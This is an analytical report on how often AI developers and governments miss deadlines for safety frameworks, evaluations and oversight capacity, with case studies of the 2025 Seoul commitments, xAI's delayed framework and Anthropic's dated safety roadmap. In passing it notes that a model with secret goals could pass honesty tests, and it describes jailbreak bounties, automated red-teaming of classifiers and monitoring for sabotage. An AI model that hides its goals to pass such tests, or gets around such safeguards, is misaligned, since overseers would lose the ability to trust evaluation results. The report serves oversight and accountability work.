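# Missed deadlines for AI safety testing and oversight capacity

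## What is promised and what counts as late

Safety capacity is the staff, computing power, tests, tools, access and procedures that people need to evaluate, attack or oversee AI systems. Governments and the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have publicly promised a good deal of this capacity, often by a specific date. For example, a company might promise to publish its testing policy before a summit, or a government might name the month in which a testing body will open. Some of these promises are met on time. In other cases, the organisation delivers nothing by the date, moves the date, or delivers less than it announced. To measure how often each of these happens, we need to define what the promises cover and when a promise counts as late.

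### The main kinds of safety capacity

The most common promise concerns a safety framework, a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides these policies into four parts: how a model could lead to catastrophe, how the company gathers evidence about the model's abilities, which safeguards it applies at each level of ability, and how it makes sure that it follows its own policy. Companies write their own frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and twelve developers had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A framework sets out what testers have to look for and what their results should trigger, but the testing itself is separate work.

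An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous. Developers build evaluations for their own models, and independent groups and government bodies build others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The work is slow because testers want to know the most a model can do, which is often more than it does when first asked. They may retrain it to stop it refusing, connect it to tools and write supporting software around it. Building the test can take even longer. AISI spent five months on a simulated company network for models to break into, and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6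 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had broken in by 1 December, in every run they completed, with their safeguards against hacking switched off for the test.

Red-teaming means testing a system or its safeguards by attacking it. The testers can be company staff, outside specialists or members of the public who are paid for each flaw they report. Unlike a fixed set of questions, a red team can adapt its attack to the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) warns that the outcome depends heavily on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws, so finding no flaws is weak evidence that the risk is low. A red team that starts on the promised day but with too little access therefore provides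 only part of the promised capacity.

Developers also use models internally to write code and do research, sometimes before releasing them to the public. Monitoring this use falls to developers because they hold the records, and it is the oversight capacity outsiders find hardest to see. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) set a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage.

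In an outside review, the evaluator, a person or body that does not work for the developer, supplies expertise and independence, while the developer supplies access to the model and to internal information, and either can be late. OpenAI's framework provides for third-party tests of a model's dangerous capabilities where the company thinks a release needs deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible" (quoted by METR). In early 2026 there was still no standard form of external audit for safety frameworks, as Bengio and colleagues note, so even an outside reviewer who arrives on time may first have to agree with the company on what to review.

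### Five forms of promise

Organisations word their promises in five different ways:

- A fixed date: Anthropic undertook to publish, by 15 December 2026, a policy proposal on evaluators who work from inside AI companies.
- An event: at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", in the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces.
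- A condition: Magic, a developer of coding models, promised detailed tests for dangerous capabilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models".
- A repeating interval: Microsoft promised to assess the models that its framework covers at least every six months.
- A share of resources: a company might pledge a tenth of its computing power to safety research.

When a promise is due by a fixed date or an event, a calendar is enough to check whether the deadline has passed. A promise tied to an event doesn't state a date, but someone other than the company usually sets one and announces it. If the organisers postpone the event, the deadline moves with it, even though the company didn't decide to delay.

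Deadlines that depend on a condition are harder to judge. In Magic's case, someone has to decide which coding models count as "frontier". The company partly settled this by setting a precise threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Once a model exceeds that score at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before much further development or any public release. The promise never falls due if the company never trains such a model. If it does train one, an outsider who does not know when the training run ended, or what the model scored, still cannot tell whether the tests are late.

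A promise tied to a condition can still be as strong as one tied to a date. Magic also said that it would halt further development if the score came before the tests were ready. Under such a rule, called a release gate, the developer may not train the model further or release it until a stated safeguard or test is in place. If the developer obeys the gate, missing capacity delays the model, whereas a missed date doesn't necessarily do so. However, outsiders can notice a missed date much more easily.

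A repeating interval, such as "every three months", does not specify when the first period starts. It may also leave open which models it covers, and whether a skipped round counts as one missed deadline or pushes back every later round. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, so a reader would need to know how Naver measures performance to tell when an evaluation is due. Under California's Senate Bill 53, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. Once a company publishes a starting date and a list of models, the interval becomes a series of fixed dates.

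A promised share of resources can be calculated in more than one way. A tenth of computing power could mean a tenth of the chips a company owns on the day of the promise, or a tenth of all the computing power it will use over several years, and in a fast-growing company these amounts are very different. Someone also has to decide which work counts as safety research. Some promises contain no number. The Seoul companies promised to assign "sufficient resources" to their commitments, and no outsider could show that they had failed to.

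Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, ran into this problem on a larger scale when they scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The text gave no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough. For example, one commitment was "empowering trust and safety teams". The researchers had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to score the companies. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show completion. The advice applies to dated promises too, because even when it is clear that a company delivered something on time, it may not be clear whether it delivered what it promised.

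### Slippage and the possible outcomes

A target date is the day by which an organisation has publicly said that a piece of capacity will exist. Slippage is the delivery date minus the first target date. Suppose a company promises a test for 1 March, announces in February that it will come on 1 June, and delivers on 1 June. The slippage is 92 days, whereas measuring from the revised date would give zero. Only slippage measured from the first date helps an outsider judge how far to trust the next date the company announces.

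Slippage measures the gap between plan and delivery, whatever the reason, so it includes delays caused by sensible changes of plan. A company may learn something in the meantime, or find more urgent work for the same engineers, as Anthropic explained when it moved one security target from 15 May to 30 September 2026 (Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) has both versions). A company does not necessarily deserve blame for such a delay.

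Deadlines matter more here than in an ordinary project because developers keep releasing models that need testing, whether or not the tests are ready. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that frontier models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, when a test is 120 days late, models can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as they could when the test was due.

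A dated promise can end in one of six ways:

- Met: the item arrived in full on or before the first target date.
- Late: the item arrived in full after that date, and the organisation had set no new one.
- Re-dated: the organisation replaced the target date with a later one, before or after it passed.
- Met in reduced form: something arrived, but it covers less than the promise did.
- Withdrawn: the organisation announced that it would no longer pursue the item.
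- Never delivered: the date passed, nothing arrived, and the organisation announced neither a new date nor a withdrawal.

A promise whose first target date still lies ahead is "not yet due", and has no outcome.

Two of these labels require judgement. "Met in reduced form" requires comparing the original wording with what was delivered, and vaguer wording makes it easier for a company to call a small delivery complete. "Never delivered" is always provisional, because the item may still appear after the count. It also depends on public evidence. Wang and colleagues gave a company no credit on a question when they did not find sufficient public evidence from the company, and they acknowledge that it may have done the work anyway. Of their 16 companies, 11 scored zero on securing model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Some of those companies may have done little, but others may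 have had good reason to withhold details of their defences that could help thieves.

### The denominator problem

A hypothetical company has made ten dated promises. It met five and delivered two more in full, one 60 days late and the other 120. It postponed the deadline for another, which is still undelivered 200 days after the original date. It withdrew a ninth shortly before the deadline, which has since passed. The tenth is not yet due.

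Five promises met is the numerator in every case. The on-time rate still ranges from 50% to 71%, depending on what goes underneath:

| Promises in the denominator | Met | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Those whose first target date has passed | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| The same, without the withdrawn promise | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Only those delivered | 5 of 7 | 71% |

If the re-dated item arrives by its new deadline and the company records it as met, the company can report an even higher on-time rate of 75% (6 of 8 delivered items).

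The rate of 5 in 9 is the most defensible. Dividing by all ten promises would penalize the company for one that is not yet due, and each new goal would lower its score on the day it was announced. Leaving out withdrawn promises would let a company keep a perfect record by withdrawing each goal it was about to miss. Some withdrawals are wise, for example when a planned check turns out to find nothing that existing checks miss. They still belong in the denominator, because people outside the company were told to expect something by a certain date and did not get it.

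With numbers this small, a single disputed label changes the result substantially. If one of the five promises counted as met turns out to have been met only in reduced form, the rate drops from 56% to 44%. The group making the promises can also change. Four more companies later joined the sixteen that had signed in Seoul, and a rate for all twenty is not comparable with a rate for the original sixteen because some of the twenty had less time to prepare.

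Average delay has a similar weakness, and it consistently underestimates slippage. If each promise met counts as zero days, the seven delivered items have an average slippage of 180 ÷ 7, or about 26 days. That figure excludes the re-dated item, which has no delivery date yet. Including the 200 days that have already passed for that item raises the average to 380 ÷ 8, or 47.5 days, which is a minimum because the item is still undelivered. The withdrawn promise will never have a delivery date, so it can't be included in any average and must be reported separately.

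Averaging only the delivered items underestimates the average delay, because the items with the longest delays are the most likely to be undelivered on the day of the count. The error is largest soon after a deadline. Thirty days after a deadline that many companies share, no delivered item can be more than thirty days late, however late the missing ones turn out to be.

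## The February 2025 deadline for safety frameworks

Promises about safety capacity are usually hard to compare because each company chooses its own task and date. The companies that signed in Seoul, however, all agreed to publish the same kind of document by the same day. The group is small, and a framework is one of the easier things to deliver, since a company can write one before it has built any tests. Still, no other promise in this field lets an outsider compare so many companies on one deadline.

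### What the companies owed

The commitments set a deadline for only one duty, publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks", according to the text AGORA reproduces. The deadline was the French summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which gave the first sixteen signatories almost nine months. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a framework published on the second day was on time. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, issued at the end of the Seoul meeting, puts the deadline "ahead of" the summit, which points to 10 February.

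The signatories also agreed on what they would describe. Each company was to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what it would do if a model reached one, up to not developing or releasing the model at all
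- keep investing in its ability to do these things
- assign roles, responsibilities and resources.

Under two further paragraphs, companies were to report publicly on how they were carrying all this out and explain what part outsiders play in checking it. The text also states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. It defines a "frontier" model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and it allows a company to change its approach if it tells the public why.

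### Who published, and when

The publication dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of the companies' frameworks. For companies with no published framework, the source is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published policies. An asterisk marks the four companies that joined after the Seoul summit.

| Company | First framework | Timing against 10 February 2025 | Latest version, September 2026 |
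|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Before | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Before | 15 April 2025 |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | Before | 17 April 2026 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Before | 7 July 2026 |
| Magic* | 2 July 2024 | Before | First version |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 7 days before | 7 April 2026 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 4 days before | First version |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 2 days before | February 2026 |
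| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 1 day before | First version |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Draft on the day, full version 191 days late | 30 June 2026 |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | 1 day after, during the summit | First version |
| NVIDIA* | 17 February 2025 | 7 days after | First version |
| IBM | Not found | Summary of existing practices only | None |
| Samsung | Not found | Framework for on-device AI only | None |
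| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI*, MiniMax* | Not found | Not found | None |

Eight of the original sixteen signatories (50%) had published before the summit opened. Counting Cohere's document, which came out on the second day, raises the share to 56%, and also counting xAI's draft raises it to 63%. Of all twenty signatories, 45% had published before the opening day and 60% had published something by 17 February.

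Naver's place in the table also depends on how a framework is defined. METR and Zhu both count its June 2024 policy, although the English version is only a summary page. In September 2024, Alaga and colleagues found only four companies with a framework, and Naver was not one of them.

Seven of the twelve frameworks first appeared between 3 and 17 February 2025. The deadline very likely caused this cluster, so the promise did get companies to write frameworks, though mostly at the last moment. As far as anyone has found, no signatory that was still without a framework a week after the deadline had published one nineteen months later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same twelve companies in March and December 2025, and Zhu's collection of September 2026 adds no others.

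An average delay would be misleading because Cohere was one day late and NVIDIA seven, while eight companies have no delivery date. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) are all in that last group, but it also includes companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

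Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may hold documents that the public has never seen. In Seoul, however, the companies promised to publish their frameworks. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had indicated by December 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

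### Publishing a framework and publishing all of it

The counts above give full credit for any document about severe risks. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that monitors AI companies, checked whether each document contained everything the company had promised. It announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025 in a press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy carried as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled all components of the commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists four of those ten as partially compliant and six as falling short.

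Six of the 16 companies (38%) received full marks, while ten (63%) published anything at all. Six companies fell short, the same number as the original signatories with no severe-risk framework. If these are the same six, four of the ten companies that published left something out.

The tracker also gives letter grades for how good each policy is on paper and, where there was evidence, in practice. Anthropic got the highest, a B-, and six companies got an F. The grades deserve less weight than the count of components, since another reader could check the count against the Seoul text, whereas the line between a B- and a C is a matter of opinion. The count also takes some judgement, because the Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague even at companies with a published policy, and someone has to decide how vague a threshold can be before it no longer counts as one.

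*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks in more detail, on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These criteria are much more demanding than the Seoul text, so a low score is not evidence of a broken promise. The scores for defining how much risk a company would accept do bear on the promise, however. No company reached 25%, and many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition, so a reader can't assess whether a model has breached them. The companies could have done better, since a framework that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

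A company can also publish a complete framework by the deadline and narrow it later. By 28 March 2025 Meta had replaced its document with an altered one under the same version number. Zhu found that the words "match or" had been removed from the statement of scope, so the policy now covered only models that exceed the most advanced ones. The Seoul definition also covers models that match them. A table of publication dates does not show this change.

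### xAI's three dates

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, has the best-documented delay of any signatory. On 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, it published an eight-page framework marked as a draft and gave itself until 10 May to publish the final version. It missed that date too. The Midas Project noticed, and Wiggers (2025) reported it for TechCrunch on 13 May in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. The finished *Risk Management Framework* is dated 20 August 2025.

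xAI met the original deadline with a reduced version of its safety framework and set a later date for the rest. It published the final version 191 days after the original deadline and 102 days after the later date. In July, when the final version was two months overdue, xAI released Grok 4 without any safety reports, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

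xAI doesn't seem to have explained any of this. AIChief's *Elon Musk's xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*, a short summary of the TechCrunch story, mentions that the company had given no official reason. Zhu later looked for a changelog, post or statement about each of xAI's four revisions and found none. The cause of the delay could be a shortage of staff, a change of plan or simple neglect, and the public record can't settle which.

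The attention is unfair to xAI in one respect. Mistral had published nothing by February and named no new date, so journalists had no second deadline to report on. A company that publishes a draft and sets a date for the rest has told the public more than one that stays silent, even if it then misses that date.

It is less clear how much the extra six months added. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, describes the draft as largely placeholders. Zhu found 42 commitments in the draft and 43 in the August version, counting any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. Both can be right, since a placeholder may be worded as a commitment. By Zhu's coding, xAI weakened or dropped 17 of the draft's commitments in the August version, strengthened 10, and added 7.

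Unlike most rival frameworks, xAI's finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal set about biology and chemistry. It also had to lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. An outsider with access to the model could have tested the second condition.

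Critics thought the numbers measured the wrong things. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objects that a model with secret goals could behave well on a test like MASK, so passing reveals little about the most serious form of misalignment. The post also says it is not credible that xAI's protections were enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing. xAI had claimed this without offering evidence. The limit on MASK is also loose, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Within weeks, xAI and its critics were disputing whether that limit applied to a new coding model.

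The next version is dated 30 December 2025, two days before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. xAI kept both numbers and widened its definition of catastrophe to fit the law, from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The threshold for damage stayed at a billion dollars. Zhu counted nine material changes, eight of which strengthened the framework or added to it. xAI had missed two voluntary deadlines by months but was on time for the legal one. This is only one case, and the legal deadline was easier to meet because xAI already had a finished document to edit.

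Six months later, xAI removed the numbers in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) of 30 June, which follows the terms of the EU code. xAI now commits to proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It also makes its evaluations a precondition for public release and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. The framework covers more kinds of risk than before, including harmful manipulation. However, xAI alone decides what is acceptable, and outsiders have no figure to check. In both 2025 versions, xAI had said it planned to add more thresholds, without giving a date. Zhu coded 24 of the 44 material changes in this revision as weaker or removed.

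The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, but xAI published no account of any revision, so it broke that part of the text too. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI's safety framework a D+, the same grade as Meta's. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers much more than frameworks, gave xAI a failing grade and ranked it seventh, down from fourth, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

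### What separated the companies that were on time

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published safety frameworks when they signed in Seoul, so they could hardly miss the deadline. Of the other thirteen original signatories, five published theirs before the February 2025 summit opened: Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, also looks like a strong predictor of early publication. All six of its members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published before the summit, compared with two of the ten other original signatories. If membership made no difference, the chance of all six being among the eight early publishers would be 45 in 12,870, or about 0.3%.

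That figure overstates the evidence for the theory, since half of the six already had policies. Without those three, all three remaining members were on time, compared with two of ten non-members, and the probability rises to 3.5%. If Cohere's document and xAI's draft also count as on time, it rises to 12%, which is weak evidence. The grouping also comes from looking at the outcome first, which makes any such pattern look stronger than it is.

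Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that the forum helped. The forum published guidance on what a framework should contain, which may have made the work easier for members. But the members are also large American companies with policy staff, and companies that take severe risks seriously are more likely to join. Sixteen cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Company size alone explains little about which signatories published frameworks. IBM and Samsung are among the largest signatories and have no severe-risk framework, while Magic, a start-up, published seven months early. IBM and Samsung may have none because they did not see themselves as building frontier models, in which case a framework would have had little to cover. That explanation is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, whose general-purpose models outside graders assess alongside those of the leading developers.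 Location doesn't explain the difference either, since G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both based in Abu Dhabi and only G42 published.

Some companies had little time to meet the deadline because they joined late. The UK government's page for the commitments records the addition of new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. NVIDIA, which joined at that stage, published its framework ten days after the update. MiniMax and 01.AI joined at the same stage but had still not published one by September 2026.

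## From release gates to dated goals at Anthropic

The Seoul commitments didn't stop a company from releasing models while its framework was overdue, as xAI did with Grok 4. Anthropic had gone further in September 2023, when it promised in its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped most of that promise and began publishing safety goals with dates. Its archive of past goals lets outsiders check how the newer approach has gone.

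### How a gate gets safeguards built

Under a release gate, a late safeguard costs the company sales. If a developer can't rule out that its new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, each week of delay in building the required safeguards is a week without revenue from that model. Managers who would normally compete with the safety team for engineers now need that team to finish. The company has also decided in advance that the safeguard is worth a delay, so nobody has to win that argument during a launch.

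Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version with the gate, describes the policy as "a public commitment". The policy's main product was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against theft of model weights and against people using models to make chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) outlined four layers of defence against misuse on its policy page: controls on who gets access, classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers as they pass), slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). It set no delivery date; under a gate, safeguards are due when a model requires them. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low.

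Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, describes the work behind this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post that gives his own views rather than the company's. Researchers developed the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Other staff, who worked in different departments and had other priorities, then had to build the classifiers into the live products, keep them cheap and fast, deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, decide who could be exempt, and get partner companies to run the same protections. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very much like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

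A commenter under the same post doubts that the result is a success, guessing that anyone serious can jailbreak almost any model in about ten hours. The commenter reports having thought about the subject for only about five hours. If the guess is right, the safeguards are weak, but the gate could still be the reason they were built.

A company can also pass a release gate by lowering the standard. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the risks in question did not depend on such people stealing a model. According to Karnofsky, some staff had believed they were aiming to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic had also loosened a requirement on a small scale in 2024, when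 it lengthened the interval between rounds of tests after finishing one round three days late.

A gate also doesn't guarantee that a safeguard covers everything. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The disclosure covers events up to 15 July 2026, so the gap must have opened by mid-August 2025, while the gate was still in force. The gap may not have broken the policy, which allowed access controls and monitoring in place of the full safeguards for internal use and trusted users. But outsiders who knew that Anthropic had met the gate's requirements could easily have assumed that the filters were on everywhere.

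### What version 3 changed

Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests had been much less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing such tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such a study ends, developers have more powerful models. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and argued that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. A study by the research institute RAND had concluded that the strongest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible".

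Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore turns the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever others do.

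Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. The first promise applies when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor but can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second applies when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Neither applies if a close competitor has poor safeguards, which is probably the most likely situation. In April 2026 the company added that it remained free to pause in other cases.

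The old promise also had an exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still took the promise as binding. The commenter under Karnofsky's post reports hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

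In place of the gate, Anthropic now has to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, policy and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and missing one doesn't delay any model. The company grades its own progress. It promises to keep past versions of the roadmap available and to discuss changes and missed goals in its risk reports, the periodic documents in which it explains how much risk it thinks its models pose. It also says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't achieve them.

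### The roadmap as a ledger

Anthropic has set twelve dated goals since February: eight in the original roadmap, two in April and two in October. The table shows their status as of 5 December 2026. The generous reading accepts the company's account of what it delivered. The strict reading counts a goal as met only if that account shows that Anthropic delivered everything in the original wording by the first target date.

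| Goal | First target | New target | Delivered or closed | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start security "moonshots" | 1 April 2026 | None | By 2 April | Met | Late, by a day |
| Data retention report | 1 April 2026 | None | 29 March | Met | Met |
| Moonshot Phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 30 September | Re-dated | Re-dated |
| Policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | None | Dated June | Met | Met |
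| Prototype for verifying outputs | 30 September 2026 | None | 30 September | Met | Met in reduced form |
| Upholding Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | None | Retired 19 October | Met in reduced form | Met in reduced form |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | 6 October 2026 | Met, 87 days early | Met in reduced form |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | Not yet due | Not yet due |
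| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Proposal on the pace of AI | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| "Leveling up" security | 1 July 2027 | None | Open | Not yet due | Not yet due |

**Data retention.** Anthropic lets many customers use its models without it keeping any of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. It promised to finish an internal report by 1 April on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards, and to either publish a new goal or announce that there would be none within six weeks of finishing. It finished the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that it would set no new goal, because it had already begun a major project on retention for certain future models and expected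 internal processes to keep that project moving without a public date. Anthropic did what it had promised, but it did not publish the report or a deadline for the retention work.

**Moonshots** are long-shot security projects meant to protect Anthropic against the world's best-resourced attackers. The company promised to choose and begin one to three of them by 1 April. It started two and logged the goal as complete on 2 April, but didn't record the exact day it met the goal. The strict reading therefore counts the goal as a day late, although a delay that short hardly matters.

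One of the two projects was a small-scale trial of extreme security, with isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical protection. Phase 1, due on 15 May, was only to list the parts needed and make a first estimate of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by 138 days, to 30 September. It had shifted the staff and other resources to a broader security goal, "leveling up across the board", because it expected that to benefit safety more. The company also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two.

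By October Anthropic had gone beyond an inventory in one respect: it had built prototype environments, was testing how much they slowed work down, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. But it had mostly set aside the physical protection in favour of other work. Anthropic believes it "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal.

**Verifying outputs.** The other moonshot was a way of signing a model's outputs to prove that they came from a particular set of weights. If an attacker secretly altered a model after training, the signature would no longer match. Anthropic reported that it had finished a working prototype on 30 September, the due date, and had begun signing all its internal model traffic. The system had already caught one harmless fault. In the same update, the company replaced the term "provable inference" with "inference verification", saying that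 there are several ways to get high assurance and the old name suggested too narrow an approach. Since the original goal was a provable signature, it counts as reduced on the strict reading, though a reader with access to the prototype might well disagree.

Anthropic promised a policy roadmap with ambitious proposals for managing the industry's risks worldwide, including requirements that grow stricter as models become more capable. On 8 July, a week after the deadline, it announced that it had already met the goal with its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which is dated June and so counts as on time. The document recommends both duties for developers, such as testing and outside evaluation, and public investment in resilience against biological and cyber attacks. It covers what governments should do "in the near term", so it is debatable whether it amounts to a full roadmap.

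**Claude's constitution.** This document describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. The goal had several parts, due on 1 October:

- keep the public text in line with the one used in training
- check a representative sample of training data against it
- assess models for misaligned behaviour, partly with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings
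- thoroughly red-team the company's arguments that its models are aligned.

On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal. It had kept the text current and used interpretability in all its recent system cards. It had run the check on training data but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had red-teamed its alignment arguments less extensively than planned and gave no reason. The goal could also fairly be labelled "withdrawn", but most of the work was done by then, and neither label counts as on time.

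Anthropic had also loosened the first part in July, in what it called a clarification. Originally it had to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when the company deploys a model trained on the changed text. If Anthropic revised the constitution in January and deployed the model in April, the deadline would move from April to July.

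**Automated red-teaming.** This is the best result among the dated goals. Anthropic pays members of the public for jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme, and it aimed to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants together. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027. The system it built attempted eight questions from the bounty programme on each of three generations of classifiers. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

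The 24 comparisons are not independent, since the same eight questions appear three times, but a result this lopsided is hard to attribute to luck. A more serious limitation is that the goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes used only classifiers for biological weapons, which is why the strict reading marks the goal as reduced. When Anthropic announced the result, it had not yet published the detailed account it planned. Outsiders would want that account to show whether the system had learned from earlier human submissions.

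Anthropic's next open goal, due on 15 December 2026, is a proposal on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who pays them and what protects their independence. Two large engineering projects are due on 1 January: the central records of AI development, and a system that investigates attempts to misuse models for cyber attacks with little or no human help. The company can meet the goal due two weeks later either by publishing proposals on how governments could control the pace of AI development or by explaining why it decided not to.

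For the last goal, "leveling up" security, Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. In October it widened the list to cover the security of its computing platforms and the physical security of data centres. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then. If AI does reach that point in early 2027, the July deadline for the broadest security goal will be months too late.

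### The on-time rate

Of the six goals that have passed their first target date, Anthropic met four on time (67%) on the generous reading and two (33%) on the strict reading. Reclassifying one goal changes the rate by 17 percentage points, so the range is more informative than either figure.

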